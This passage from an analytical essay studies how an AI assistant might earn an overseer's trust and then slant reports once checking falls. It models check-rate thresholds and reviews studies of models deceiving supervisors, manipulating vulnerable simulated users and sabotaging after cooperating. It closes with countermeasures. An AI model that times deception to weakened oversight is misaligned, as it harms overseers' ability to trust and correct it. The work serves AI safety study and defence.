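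In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) handles this problem for overseers that are AI models. In her game, four agents each hold one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, and an agent that proposes a wrong password dies. Chen compares each model with a copy of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games, and counts only the difference as trust. With a reliable teammate, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 for its memoryless copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7, compared with 6.2 for its copy, so most of its checking did not depend on memory of earlier games.

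Nobody can erase a human overseer's memory. The nearest substitute is to randomly assign people to see different track records, give them all the same reports, and compare how often each group checks the reports. This measures the average difference between groups, which may not match how a track record affects the particular person an assistant is dealing with.

### Overseers who differ

Averaging over overseers can hide the incentive. Suppose half of all overseers behave like the one in the example, and the other half check 80% of reports regardless of the record, like the "disbelievers" in Guo and Yang's experiment. The average check rates at the three levels are then 80%, 60% and 50%. Even at 50%, a slanted report is worth half a point, less than an honest one. An analyst who solved the model for this average overseer would conclude that the assistant has no reason to slant any report.

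If the assistant can tell the two kinds of people apart, it gains 3.944 points from each trusting overseer and nothing from the others. The analyst should therefore solve the model separately for each kind of person and then average the results. An assistant that can't tell them apart faces something like the average, although it could learn more from how each person responds. The range of people in the model and the assistant's ability to recognise them both matter as much as the typical person.

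*Trust or Check?* (2026) simulates users who learn from experience whether to trust an AI system or check it. It identifies a mix of user strategies as a key to a robust, trustworthy society. An incentive model needs more than one kind of user to represent this effect.

### Ability and motive in one number

A single level of trust combines the belief that the assistant can get things right with the belief that it wants to. Two overseers can therefore have the same middling trust for different reasons, one because the assistant makes honest mistakes and the other because she once suspected it of shading the truth. If both then catch a slanted report, the first may treat it as another mistake, while the second may stop using the assistant.

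Over five reports, it makes little difference whether the overseer dismisses the assistant for good after catching one slanted report or only lowers her trust. Either way, the assistant's best plan from low trust is to write two honest reports and then slant, which is worth 8.344 points. Over 100 reports, the assistant will slant about 70 if she only lowers her trust each time she catches it. If she dismisses it, it will stay honest until the last five reports and slant three or four of those on average before she catches it or the work ends. The analyst's assumption about how she interprets a caught report therefore matters much more than the exact check rates.

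A count of good and bad results can also be too crude, even if the overseer never thinks about motives. In Yujiao Chen's game, the order of the failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed. When the two failures were far apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as after a single failure. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a model that tracks trust with two running totals predicts no such gap. If it gave recent failures more weight, it would, if anything, predict more suspicion when the failures were far apart.

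An analyst can fix this by adding to the state, for example with one number for the belief about the AI's ability, another for the belief about its motive, and a record of whether the last report failed. Each addition multiplies the number of states and requires more data to estimate. With three levels for each belief and a yes-or-no record, a model that had three states of trust would now have 18 states.

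### Overseers who respond to the assistant's strategy

So far, the overseer has reacted to results by a fixed rule, without asking what the assistant is likely to be planning. Perret and colleagues move towards a more adaptive overseer by letting agents copy whichever strategies earn the most. A trusting agent monitors its partner every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, and then only occasionally. If it discovers a defection, it goes back to monitoring every round. An exploiting agent cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects.

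In their formula, whether exploitation is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the partner still monitors once trust is established. Suppose cooperation earns 1 point per round, defecting against a cooperator earns 2, trust takes five rounds to establish and the game lasts 25 rounds. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, an exploiter averages about 22.6 points if its partner still monitors 10% of rounds, less than the 25 it would earn by cooperating throughout. At 5% monitoring, it averages about 30.7, more than it would earn by cooperating.

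Perret and colleagues also found that reduced monitoring often helps cooperation, most strongly when the temptation to defect is large. Less monitoring can prevent feuds over accidents, because an agent that isn't checking on its partner doesn't retaliate for the partner's mistakes.

A fully strategic overseer would choose her check rate based on the assistant's incentives, and this can overturn predictions that assume a fixed rule. Suppose that checking a single report lowers the overseer's score by 1 point and that catching a slanted one prevents a loss of 10. If she were sure that the report was honest, she wouldn't check it, but then the assistant would slant it. In equilibrium, she checks about 43% of the time, which makes the assistant indifferent between honesty and slanting. The assistant slants 10% of the time, which makes her indifferent about checking.

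Raising the assistant's penalty for being caught from 3 points to 10 doesn't make it more honest in equilibrium. It still slants 10% of the time, and the overseer checks only about 21% of reports, fewer than before. If the check rate were fixed, the harsher penalty would make the assistant slant less.

### What structural causal games add

An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent this mutual dependence, because it shows what each agent observes and does but not how the agent arrived at its decision rule. Hammond and colleagues add a variable for each decision rule and another for the numbers that govern each of the game's other parts. Arrows between these new variables show which rules depend on which. The overseer's checking rule can depend on the assistant's reporting rule and vice versa, so the arrows can form a cycle. The analyst also states how each agent picks its rule. For example,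 the overseer could follow a fixed trust curve in one version of the model and choose its best response in another.

The framework then separates changes that agents learn about before choosing their rules, and so can adapt to, from changes made afterwards without their knowledge. In an example by Hammond and colleagues, hard-working and lazy people decide whether to go to university, and an employer sees only who has a degree. Suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university. If the employer knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, and workers average 4.25 points. But if someone secretly forces workers to go, the employer still treats a degree as it did before, and workers average either −1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on which equilibrium the two sides were in.

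The same distinction applies to the five reports. Suppose the overseer never lets her check rate fall below 50%. If the assistant knows this rule, it has no incentive to slant any of the reports and writes five honest ones. If it doesn't know, it follows its old plan, and her chance of catching at least one slanted report rises from 49% to 87.5%. An analyst who ignored this difference could mistake the honest reports the assistant writes when it knows the rule for evidence that the assistant is honest.

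A structural causal game may give several answers to one question because a game can have several equilibria. This is inconvenient, but it accurately reflects repeated games, which usually have many equilibria. The analyst can still check whether a conclusion holds in all of them, or look for the worst one. Hammond and colleagues also assume that the agents know the game's parameters, which is a strong assumption for an overseer who isn't sure what the assistant wants.

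Structural causal games also allow a definition of deception that covers the honest phase. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others, *Honesty is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
- the other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false;
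- the deceiver doesn't believe the claim itself.

Under this behavioural definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had seen that the claim was false.

In one example, an army has a 90% chance of being strong. It either defends or retreats while an enemy watches, and the enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. When the army is weak, it defends anyway, the enemy believes it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

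A slanted report that the overseer leaves unchecked easily meets the definition of deception. The early reports are accurate, but when she lowers her check rate, she acts on the claim "this assistant will still be honest when I check less", which is false and which the patient assistant doesn't believe. If the assistant wrote the accurate reports in order to lower her check rate, it was deceiving her about its future conduct. An analyst who tested each report separately for deception would find none until the slanted third report.

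Sahbane and colleagues tested their method only on single-step games with the target's strategy held fixed. Their check for deception also runs through every possible setting of the game, which they expect to become impractical in larger problems. Applying the definition to months of reports is therefore a proposal that nobody has yet shown to work.

### What survives a wrong model of trust

Any particular model of the overseer will be wrong somewhere, so the analyst needs to know which results depend on the details. Changing one assumption at a time in the five-report example gives:

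| Change to the model | Best total | Trust leverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.944 | 3.944 |
| An unchecked slanted report doesn't raise trust | 8.944 | 3.944 |
| A caught slanted report lowers trust by only one level | 9.256 | 4.256 |
| The overseer dismisses the assistant when she catches it | 8.344 | 3.344 |
| Two good reports are needed to raise trust by a level | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| The check rate is known never to fall below 50% | 5 | 0 |

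The assumption in the second row looks important but makes no difference, because the best plan never relies on a slanted report to raise trust. It slants a report only when trust is already at its maximum or when the report is the last one.

The most robust result is the order of the build-then-exploit pattern, in which the assistant starts with honest reports and slants later ones. This happens in every row except the last, and Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues found the same order under most of the settings they simulated. The pattern requires only that good results lower the check rate, that the check rate can fall far enough for deception to score better than honesty on average, and that enough later scores count. In the example, deception starts to score better at a check rate of about 43%, a threshold that depends only on the scores, not on how trust works.

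The timing and scale of the betrayal are far less certain. They depend on how quickly trust rises, how the overseer interprets what she catches, and how many reports remain, which are usually the things analysts know least about. The assistant may not know them either, and a planner with wrong beliefs about its partner can pursue a manipulation that doesn't even benefit the planner. An analyst can therefore use the model to decide whether an overseer's falling check rate creates a danger, but shouldn't use it to predict the month of the betrayal.

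## What has been observed in language models, their users and human impostors

To find out whether real AI systems behave like the assistant in these models, researchers need evidence of four things: that the overseer trusts the system more as its record improves, that she checks it less as her trust rises, that it deceives more when she checks less, and that its earlier honesty served the later deception. The fourth needs separate evidence because a good record followed by a lapse could have many other causes. Researchers have studied each of the four, but rarely together.

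### Users who stop approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. In early 2026, it asked permission before each action unless the user turned these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40% by the time they had 750.

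Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as a sign that trust builds steadily. It adds that new users start with manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering that they can change this. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts. People who never came to trust the tool may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remained.

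Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder read the same figures more cautiously, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

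Whether this new form of oversight would catch a deceptive assistant depends on why people interrupt. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons can see that the work has stalled or gone off course, but a slanted report looks like work that is going well.

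Lighter supervision can also be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, and Anthropic warns that the shift toward lighter supervision may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The overseer's work with her source documents is closer to work in those fields.

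### How often people catch a dangerous command

Approval settings show only how often users review an assistant's actions, while its incentives depend on how often they catch a bad one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

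Under the scoring used earlier, an honest report would be worth 1 point, while a slanted one would be worth 2.8 at a 17% chance of detection and about 3.7 at 5%. An AI that faced reviewers like these would not need to build trust first, because deceiving them would already score higher than honesty at the start of the session. A long run of harmless requests would add only 0.8 points.

The experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are with work that matters to them. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no codebase of their own to protect. The experiment also didn't measure trust, so boredom could explain the decline within a session. Real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. They seem to save their attention for decisions that look important, so a single check rate doesn't describe them well.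 A deceptive assistant would therefore do better to hide something in a routine command than in a plan.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that the classifier still missed 11%. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. A new user may therefore stop reviewing individual actions on the first day, before the assistant has any record with her. Later figures on automatic approval will also be weaker evidence of how trust grows, because of this default.

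All of these measurements come from the company that sells the product. Outside researchers have begun to receive data, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, chose questions about roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave METR only totals and descriptions of groups, but METR is free to publish unwelcome findings. The sample doesn't follow individual users over time, so METR can't use it to tell whether a person checks less as she gains experience. It does span the release of a new model, so METR could compare how people used Claude Code before and after, which could help settle whether users carry their trust over to a new version.

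### Deception over fourteen linked tasks

Research on the AI's side of the relationship mostly uses simulations. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup, from market analysis to a launch plan. Another model, GPT-5-mini, acted as supervisor. It reviewed up to three attempts at each task and kept a score, from −1 to 1 and starting at 0, for its trust in the model doing the work. Each task had a 50% chance of bringing an unwelcome event, such as missing survey data or an impatient investor. After the last task, GPT-5 audited the whole record and marked which responses were deceptive.

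The researchers tested 11 models, with 20 runs each. The auditor flagged between 21% of responses (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79% (DeepSeek V3-0324). Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The rates also depended on the setting. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 31% to 56% when the tasks were about planning a student event instead.

Models that deceived more generally earned less trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a deception rate of 25%, had an average trust score of 0.46, while DeepSeek V3-0324 averaged −0.90. The supervisor noticed much of the deception and withdrew its trust, so these models were not exploiting a good reputation. Deception and trust were less closely related among the more trusted models. OpenAI's o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 but had a higher trust score (0.30 compared with 0.09). That gap is uncertain with only 20 runs per model, but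 it suggests that a supervisor's trust can be a poor guide to which model is deceiving it.

Even a patient deceiver would have had little incentive to build trust in this simulation. A task counted as complete when the supervisor's satisfaction with that piece of work passed a threshold, and the supervisor was told not to let low trust from earlier rounds reduce its satisfaction if it found no deception in the current one. The performer's work could change the supervisor's trust, but trust mainly affected the tone of the feedback and had almost no effect on the performer's success.

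The deception in the study looks more like an attempt to cover up difficulties. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor also deceived more (correlation 0.72). As events put DeepSeek V3.1 under more pressure, its deception rate rose from 21% of responses at the low level to 48% at the critical level. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% at low pressure to 65% at high pressure, then fell to 51% at the critical level, where it tended to remind itself to be honest.

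Xu and colleagues also tested whether an auditor needs a long record to detect deception. One version of the auditor saw only the step after each event, and the other could use the whole record up to that point. The second found 7.1% more cases. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases were omissions or misstatements that came several turns after the event that prompted them. That is less than 1% of all the cases the second version found, although Xu and colleagues call it a substantial portion. Most of the deception in these runs was visible close to the event, perhaps because the study was designed so that the models gained nothing by waiting to deceive.

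### Deciding whom to deceive

An AI that waits to exploit trust also has to recognise when its target is vulnerable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings, for example by claiming that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

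This is good evidence that training can make a model's deception depend on whom it is talking to. An evaluator who tested such a model with ordinary users would find nothing wrong. A model that can distinguish a gullible user from a wary one might also learn to distinguish an overseer who has stopped checking from one who still checks. But the vulnerable users in the experiment were vulnerable from the start, so the models only had to find them, not make them vulnerable through months of good work.

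Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it replies. *OpenDeception* (2025), by Yichen Wu, Xudong Pan and colleagues, gives a model a role and a goal, such as selling a product, and has it talk to a simulated user. The researchers checked the model's written reasoning for an intention to deceive and found one in more than 80% of conversations across 11 models. A model that earns trust to exploit it later would need to estimate how far a user trusts it and adjust its next move, and this kind of reasoning could show it doing so. However, each scenario is a separate conversation, so the model cannot earn trust in one and exploit it in a later one.

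### Promises in repeated games

Repeated games include the later rounds that a single episode lacks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

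Several groups of agents broke their word early and mostly kept it later, the reverse of what they would have done if they had been building trust in order to exploit it. In a game where each agent chooses how much to contribute to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round. By the ninth round, GPT-5.2 broke only 1%. Claude broke 8% in the tenth, while its agents' average trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 4.2. An opportunist that expected the tenth round to be the last would have broken its word then. These agents seem to have learned from the early rounds that deceiving each other didn't benefit them.

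Broken announcements became more common over time only for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everybody loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice for the group. The model broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and at least a third by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the sacrifice to others once they had shown they would make it. That resembles exploiting a partner's good behaviour, but only 4.5% of these breaches appeared in the agents' private plans beforehand. The model apparently switched its choice after receiving the other announcements.

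In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had already described more than 90% of the breaches in their private plans. These plans covered only a single round, and a written plan may not reflect what drove the model's choice. Breaking an announcement isn't always harmful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

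When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. Gaps in their earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The losing agents had trusted announcements before they had any reason to, and kept doing so despite the evidence from later rounds. Every agent saw every action, so deception couldn't stay hidden and no agent could become less watchful. The games therefore don't include the falling rate of checks that makes waiting worthwhile for the assistant.

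### Evil players who wait

One experiment comes closer to honesty adopted to enable later deception. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game in which a minority of players are secretly evil. In each round, the players choose a team for a mission, and a single evil member can make the mission fail. An evil player can instead let early missions succeed so that the others keep choosing it for later ones.

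Evil players used this strategy in 5 of 6 games when the models had a medium budget for reasoning, and in 4 of 6 when they had a high one. With a low budget, they used it in none of the 6 games in the same comparison and in 27 of 76 other five-player games. More reasoning thus seems to make the strategy more common, though the samples are small and there was no further increase from the medium budget to the high one.

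Three things weaken the comparison between Avalon and an AI assistant. The rules tell evil players to sabotage missions, so the models didn't acquire that goal on their own. Human players also know the strategy of letting an early mission succeed to win trust well, and the models may have read about it. Finally, the first mission in a five-player game has a team of two, so a player who sabotages it becomes one of two suspects. Letting it succeed can be a way to avoid exposure as well as to win trust.

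The same paper shows that reputation affected what players were allowed to do. Five agents played 50 games in a row and kept notes on each other. The two players with the most favourable descriptions after 20 games joined 46% more mission teams in the remaining games than the two with the least favourable ones. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's good reputation was no evidence of whether they were evil in the current game. Some agents noticed this, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". The overseer in reputation theory has this kind of suspicion, unlike a complacent one.

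### A contributor who earned the right to publish

The clearest example of the full pattern is a human attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it almost alone for years. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public emails and code records in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

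In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more useful work followed. In the spring of 2022, people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, that this was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could add changes directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan released a new version of the program for the first time and became the contact for a Google service that tests such software for faults.

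In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to computers that used it. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, when he investigated why logins on a test machine were using more processor time than they should. He reported it to a public security mailing list on March 29, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the compromised version.

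Jia Tan had contributed for about 28 months before publishing the backdoor. During that time, trust brought new permissions as well as lighter review. The most valuable gain was the right to publish the program, which a model that included only Collin's check rate would miss. Jia Tan's good record was only part of the reason for this trust. Collin was also exhausted and under pressure to accept help, so he might have given the same powers to a less impressive contributor.

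Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. The early work could in principle have been sincere, and the plan formed later. The complaints that pushed Collin to share control make a long-running plan more likely, though their connection to Jia Tan has only been inferred.

The case shows that the pattern can succeed against competent people in a project whose code anyone can inspect. It is weaker evidence about how often to expect the pattern. A single attempt took more than two years of skilled work, which probably discourages most people from trying. The work would be much less of a deterrent to an AI system that was going to do it anyway.

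### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows the full pattern in an AI system. The Claude Code figures show people checking less, but don't measure whether an assistant takes advantage of it. Williams and colleagues' models chose vulnerable targets without having to win their trust. In Avalon, some players cooperate early and sabotage later, but the game assigns them sabotage as a goal. To test the full pattern, an experiment would have to let an assistant's record change how closely somebody checks it, give the assistant something to gain from deception, and examine why it was honest at first.

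In an experiment, the assistant could write 20 reports about a fictional supplier and keep notes between them. Its stated goal would be to get the supplier's contract renewed, with no instruction to deceive anyone and no mention of trust. The experimenters would write the source documents, some of which would contain bad news, so they would know what an accurate report should include.

1. Human overseers read the reports, with pay for catching errors and for other work they could do in the same time. The experimenters randomly give some of them an assistant with a perfect record and others one with a mediocre record. They then measure the overseers' trust, how often they open the source documents, and how many planted errors they find.
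2. Copies of the assistant receive identical documents, but their notes give different figures for how often the overseer checks. If copies that expect fewer checks slant more reports, their deception depends on oversight.
3. Other copies start with an overseer who checks 40% of reports. Half learn that she will check only 20% of later reports if the first ones prove reliable. The other half learn that a fixed schedule will lower the rate to 20% whatever they write.

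The third part tests the purpose of early honesty with Ward and colleagues' method of guaranteeing the outcome. With the scoring from the earlier examples, different kinds of assistant should behave as follows:

| Kind of assistant | First report, if lower checking must be earned | First report, if lower checking is guaranteed | Later reports, at 20% checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest |
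| Myopic and out for points | Slanted | Slanted | Slanted |
| Patient and out for points | Honest | Slanted | Slanted |

Only the patient deceiver changes its first report when the guarantee removes the need to earn trust. This change gains it just 0.2 points in the two-report example, so the experimenters should choose stakes that make the gain larger. They should also confirm that the assistant believes the guarantee, for instance by asking separate copies to predict how often the overseer will check after an honest report and after a slanted one.

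Suppose 10% of assistants slant the first report when they have to earn reduced checking, and 30% do when it is guaranteed. The experimenters would need about 62 assistants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The comparison needs only each assistant's first report, so it would take few resources to run with a simulated overseer. The experimenters would need the full series of reports to find out whether the same assistants later exploited the trust they had earned.

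Ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a model may become less accurate as its notes grow longer. The experimenters can distinguish mistakes from slanting by comparing errors that help the supplier with errors that hurt it. Ordinary mistakes should include both kinds, while slanting should mainly produce errors that help the supplier. Giving each assistant the documents in a different random order would also keep a few difficult ones at the end from being mistaken for betrayal.

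A negative result would be hard to interpret, since a model that recognised the test might stay honest throughout. A positive result would show that a model can earn trust and later exploit it when its instructions give it a suitable goal. To learn whether training alone can produce that goal, the experimenters would have to train some copies of the model on each report's score separately and others on the total score for a series, then run the same comparison on both.

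## Ways to make earned trust less exploitable

Developers and overseers can reduce what a model would gain by abusing trust, even without knowing whether it would do so. An assistant has an incentive to build trust only if honest reports raise the overseer's trust, higher trust brings fewer checks or more important work, and the assistant gives weight to what it will gain from this later. Removing any of these conditions removes the incentive, but the overseer also loses some of the benefit of relying on the assistant. Some remedies also leave her vulnerable to an assistant that never plans ahead and simply slants its reports whenever she checks too few of them.

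### Keeping the check rate up

In the running example, slanting scores better than honesty only when the overseer checks fewer than 3/7 of the reports, or about 43%. If she checks more than 3/7 at every level of trust, slanting never scores better than honesty in any episode. The assistant's best total is then 1 point per report whether her trust is low or high, so it gains nothing by building trust. This holds however patient the assistant is and however her trust responds to its record.

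The threshold depends on the scoring. If an honest report earns v points, an undetected slant earns G and a detected one loses L, the overseer needs:

c > (G − v) / (G + L)

If one unusual report offered the assistant 20 points for slanting instead of 4, she would have to check reports like it more than 83% of the time. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 27 would lower the usual threshold to just under 10%, if the penalty counts in the assistant's objective and she doesn't respond by checking even less. But she would also impose that larger penalty on an honest assistant whenever she mistook an error for a slant. She may need fewer checks if dismissal is a real threat, because the formula, unlike the honesty condition, ignores the future earnings that a dismissed assistant would lose.

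If her checks find only 60% of slants, she has to check more than 71% of reports. She must also choose them unpredictably. Checking an average of 50% of reports doesn't protect her if she checks every long report and no short ones, because the assistant can slant the short ones. The assistant also has to know about the rule, or it may follow its old plan.

Suppose, as before, that she loses 1 point for each check and 10 points for each undetected slant. If she checks 45% of reports instead of 20%, she loses an extra quarter of a point per report. If an assistant slants every report when she checks only 20%, she loses 8 points per report to undetected slants. The extra checks are therefore worthwhile if she thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that her trusted assistant would do this. However, she can never stop checking a large share of its work. If checking a report takes as long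 as writing one, even an honest assistant will save her at most 55% of the work.

The complacency experiments and Anthropic's test of dangerous commands make it doubtful that people can keep checking an AI's reports carefully by willpower. It would probably help if someone other than the overseer chose at random which reports to check and kept testing the overseer with planted errors.

Automated checks like Anthropic's classifier don't get tired, but a misleading summary may be much harder to recognise than a destructive command. These experiments measured only how well people and software detect problems, not whether a guaranteed check rate makes a language model more honest.

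### Starting with small stakes

An overseer can also limit what trust unlocks by giving a new assistant minor reports and slowly adding more important ones. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a manager who decides how large a project to give an agent in each period. If the agent cooperates on a project of size *a*, between 0 and 1, both sides earn *a* points. If it betrays her, it earns *x* times *a*, she loses an amount proportional to *a*, and the relationship ends.

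Compare betraying now with cooperating once and betraying on the next project. With a discount factor of d, the agent prefers to betray now if:

next size / present size < (x − 1) / (d × x)

Suppose d is 0.9 and x is 20. At full size, the agent earns 20 points by betraying and only 10 by cooperating forever, so it will betray her eventually. If projects grow by less than about 5.6% each time, it betrays her on the first one, when she has little to lose. But if she moves from a tenth of full size to full size after a single success, the agent gets 2 points by betraying now and 18.1 by waiting. It therefore waits, and she learns nothing from its good conduct on the small project.

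The more patient the deceiver, the slower the increases have to be. If d is 0.99 and x is 200, projects can grow by only about 0.5% at a time, and she would need more than 450 projects to go from a tenth of full size to full size.

Slow growth gives up much of the value of an honest agent. With the first set of numbers and growth of 5%, the manager needs 48 steps to reach full size. After discounting, an honest agent is then worth about 1.8 points to her, compared with 10 if she trusts it fully from the start. If she would lose 10 points from a betrayal at full size, the slow schedule is better than immediate full trust only when she thinks the agent is less than about 52% likely to be honest.

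In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) found a similar trade-off among people playing for money. In their game, a sender earned 24 points by not trusting a receiver. Low trust earned 32 if the receiver honoured it and 20 if not, while high trust earned 56 or nothing. A second version had no options between no trust and high trust. Across four pairs of games with different payoffs and receivers, the intermediate options raised the players' joint earnings in only one pair. In that pair, some receivers were computers programmed always to betray, and trust paid relatively little. In the others, most senders were willing to trust fully, so gradual trust either made no difference or reduced the gains.

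The schedule must also be credible. After a few successes, the overseer will be tempted to speed it up, and an agent that expects this has a reason to wait before exploiting her trust. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who can revise their arrangement as they learn about each other. Its renegotiation condition selects an outcome in which good and bad partners separate less quickly than in the most efficient outcomes described in *Starting Small and Commitment*. An overseer may therefore do better with a timetable that she can't change on her own.

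In Hua and Watson's model, the manager always notices a betrayal. But an overseer who rarely checks minor reports may miss the early slanted ones that small stakes are supposed to draw out. She therefore has to check the least important reports carefully, even though checking them seems least worthwhile.

Small trials are better at revealing ability than honesty. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that place a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can handle a large project. A deceptive assistant might pass a small trial by behaving well until the stakes are higher, but patience won't help a supplier that can't do the work.

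A permanent limit on what trust can unlock works without detecting who is untrustworthy. It reduces the damage from a betrayal, but if the assistant's gains and penalties shrink in the same proportion, the 3/7 threshold stays the same and the temptation remains. In the XZ case, requiring two maintainers to approve every release would have made Jia Tan's record less valuable, but Lasse Collin needed to hand over the very work this rule would have restricted. The evidence for starting small comes from economic theory and laboratory experiments with people, so it doesn't show how a language model would respond to being trusted with more only gradually.

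### Moving the agent before it can benefit

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the later benefit with a method they call context swapping. They trained several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gave up reward to improve its surroundings then left the benefit to whichever learner arrived next.

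In the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self, cooperating adds a point to the next round's reward, which the cooperator collects itself if there is no swapping. With swapping, a defector that follows a cooperator scores 0.5, while a cooperator that follows a defector scores −1. Selection between learners then favours defectors, as the researchers intended.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most settings. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning no longer failed in any run.

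In the news recommender, swapping had no clear effect on how quickly or how far users changed. The copies began with identical users, but each copy's users then changed in response to what they saw. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping learners between copies weakens the incentive without removing it. When they repeated the experiment, swapping slowed learning at first, and users' interests changed less. But later it made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests ended up changing more.

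An organisation could apply the same idea by rotating assistants among overseers. Suppose an assistant writes for ten overseers in turn and has a discount factor of 0.9 per report. Its next report for the same overseer is then worth 35% as much to it as its current one. In the five-report model, investing in trust at the middle level becomes worthwhile at about 31%, so the organisation would need twelve overseers rather than ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would need 116.

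Rotation also doesn't stop a newly arrived instance from exploiting trust that other instances built. To prevent this, each overseer would have to return to frequent checks whenever a new instance arrived, which would use up much of the time that trust was meant to save. She would also lose what she had learned about a particular assistant's weaknesses.

Limiting the assistant's memory makes it harder to time a betrayal. In the five-report example, hiding the overseer's trust from the assistant lowers its total by only about 1 point. If it also can't tell which report it is writing, it has to slant every report with the same probability. The best probability for it is about one in seven, which earns a total of about 5.18 points and reduces its trust leverage from 3.94 points to 0.18.

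Limiting an agent's memory works only if nothing else shows how long the relationship has lasted. A date, a numbered file name or a relaxed tone in the overseer's messages could reveal this. The overseer also loses an assistant that remembers her corrections and preferences, the benefit that leads developers to add memory. MONA avoids this loss by limiting the agent's horizon instead of its memory.

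### Taking trust out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that lets an agent plan ahead but gives it no reason to influence "delicate" parts of its surroundings. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example, and an overseer's trust seems to be another.

A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

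value of an action = expected reward if the agent takes it, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

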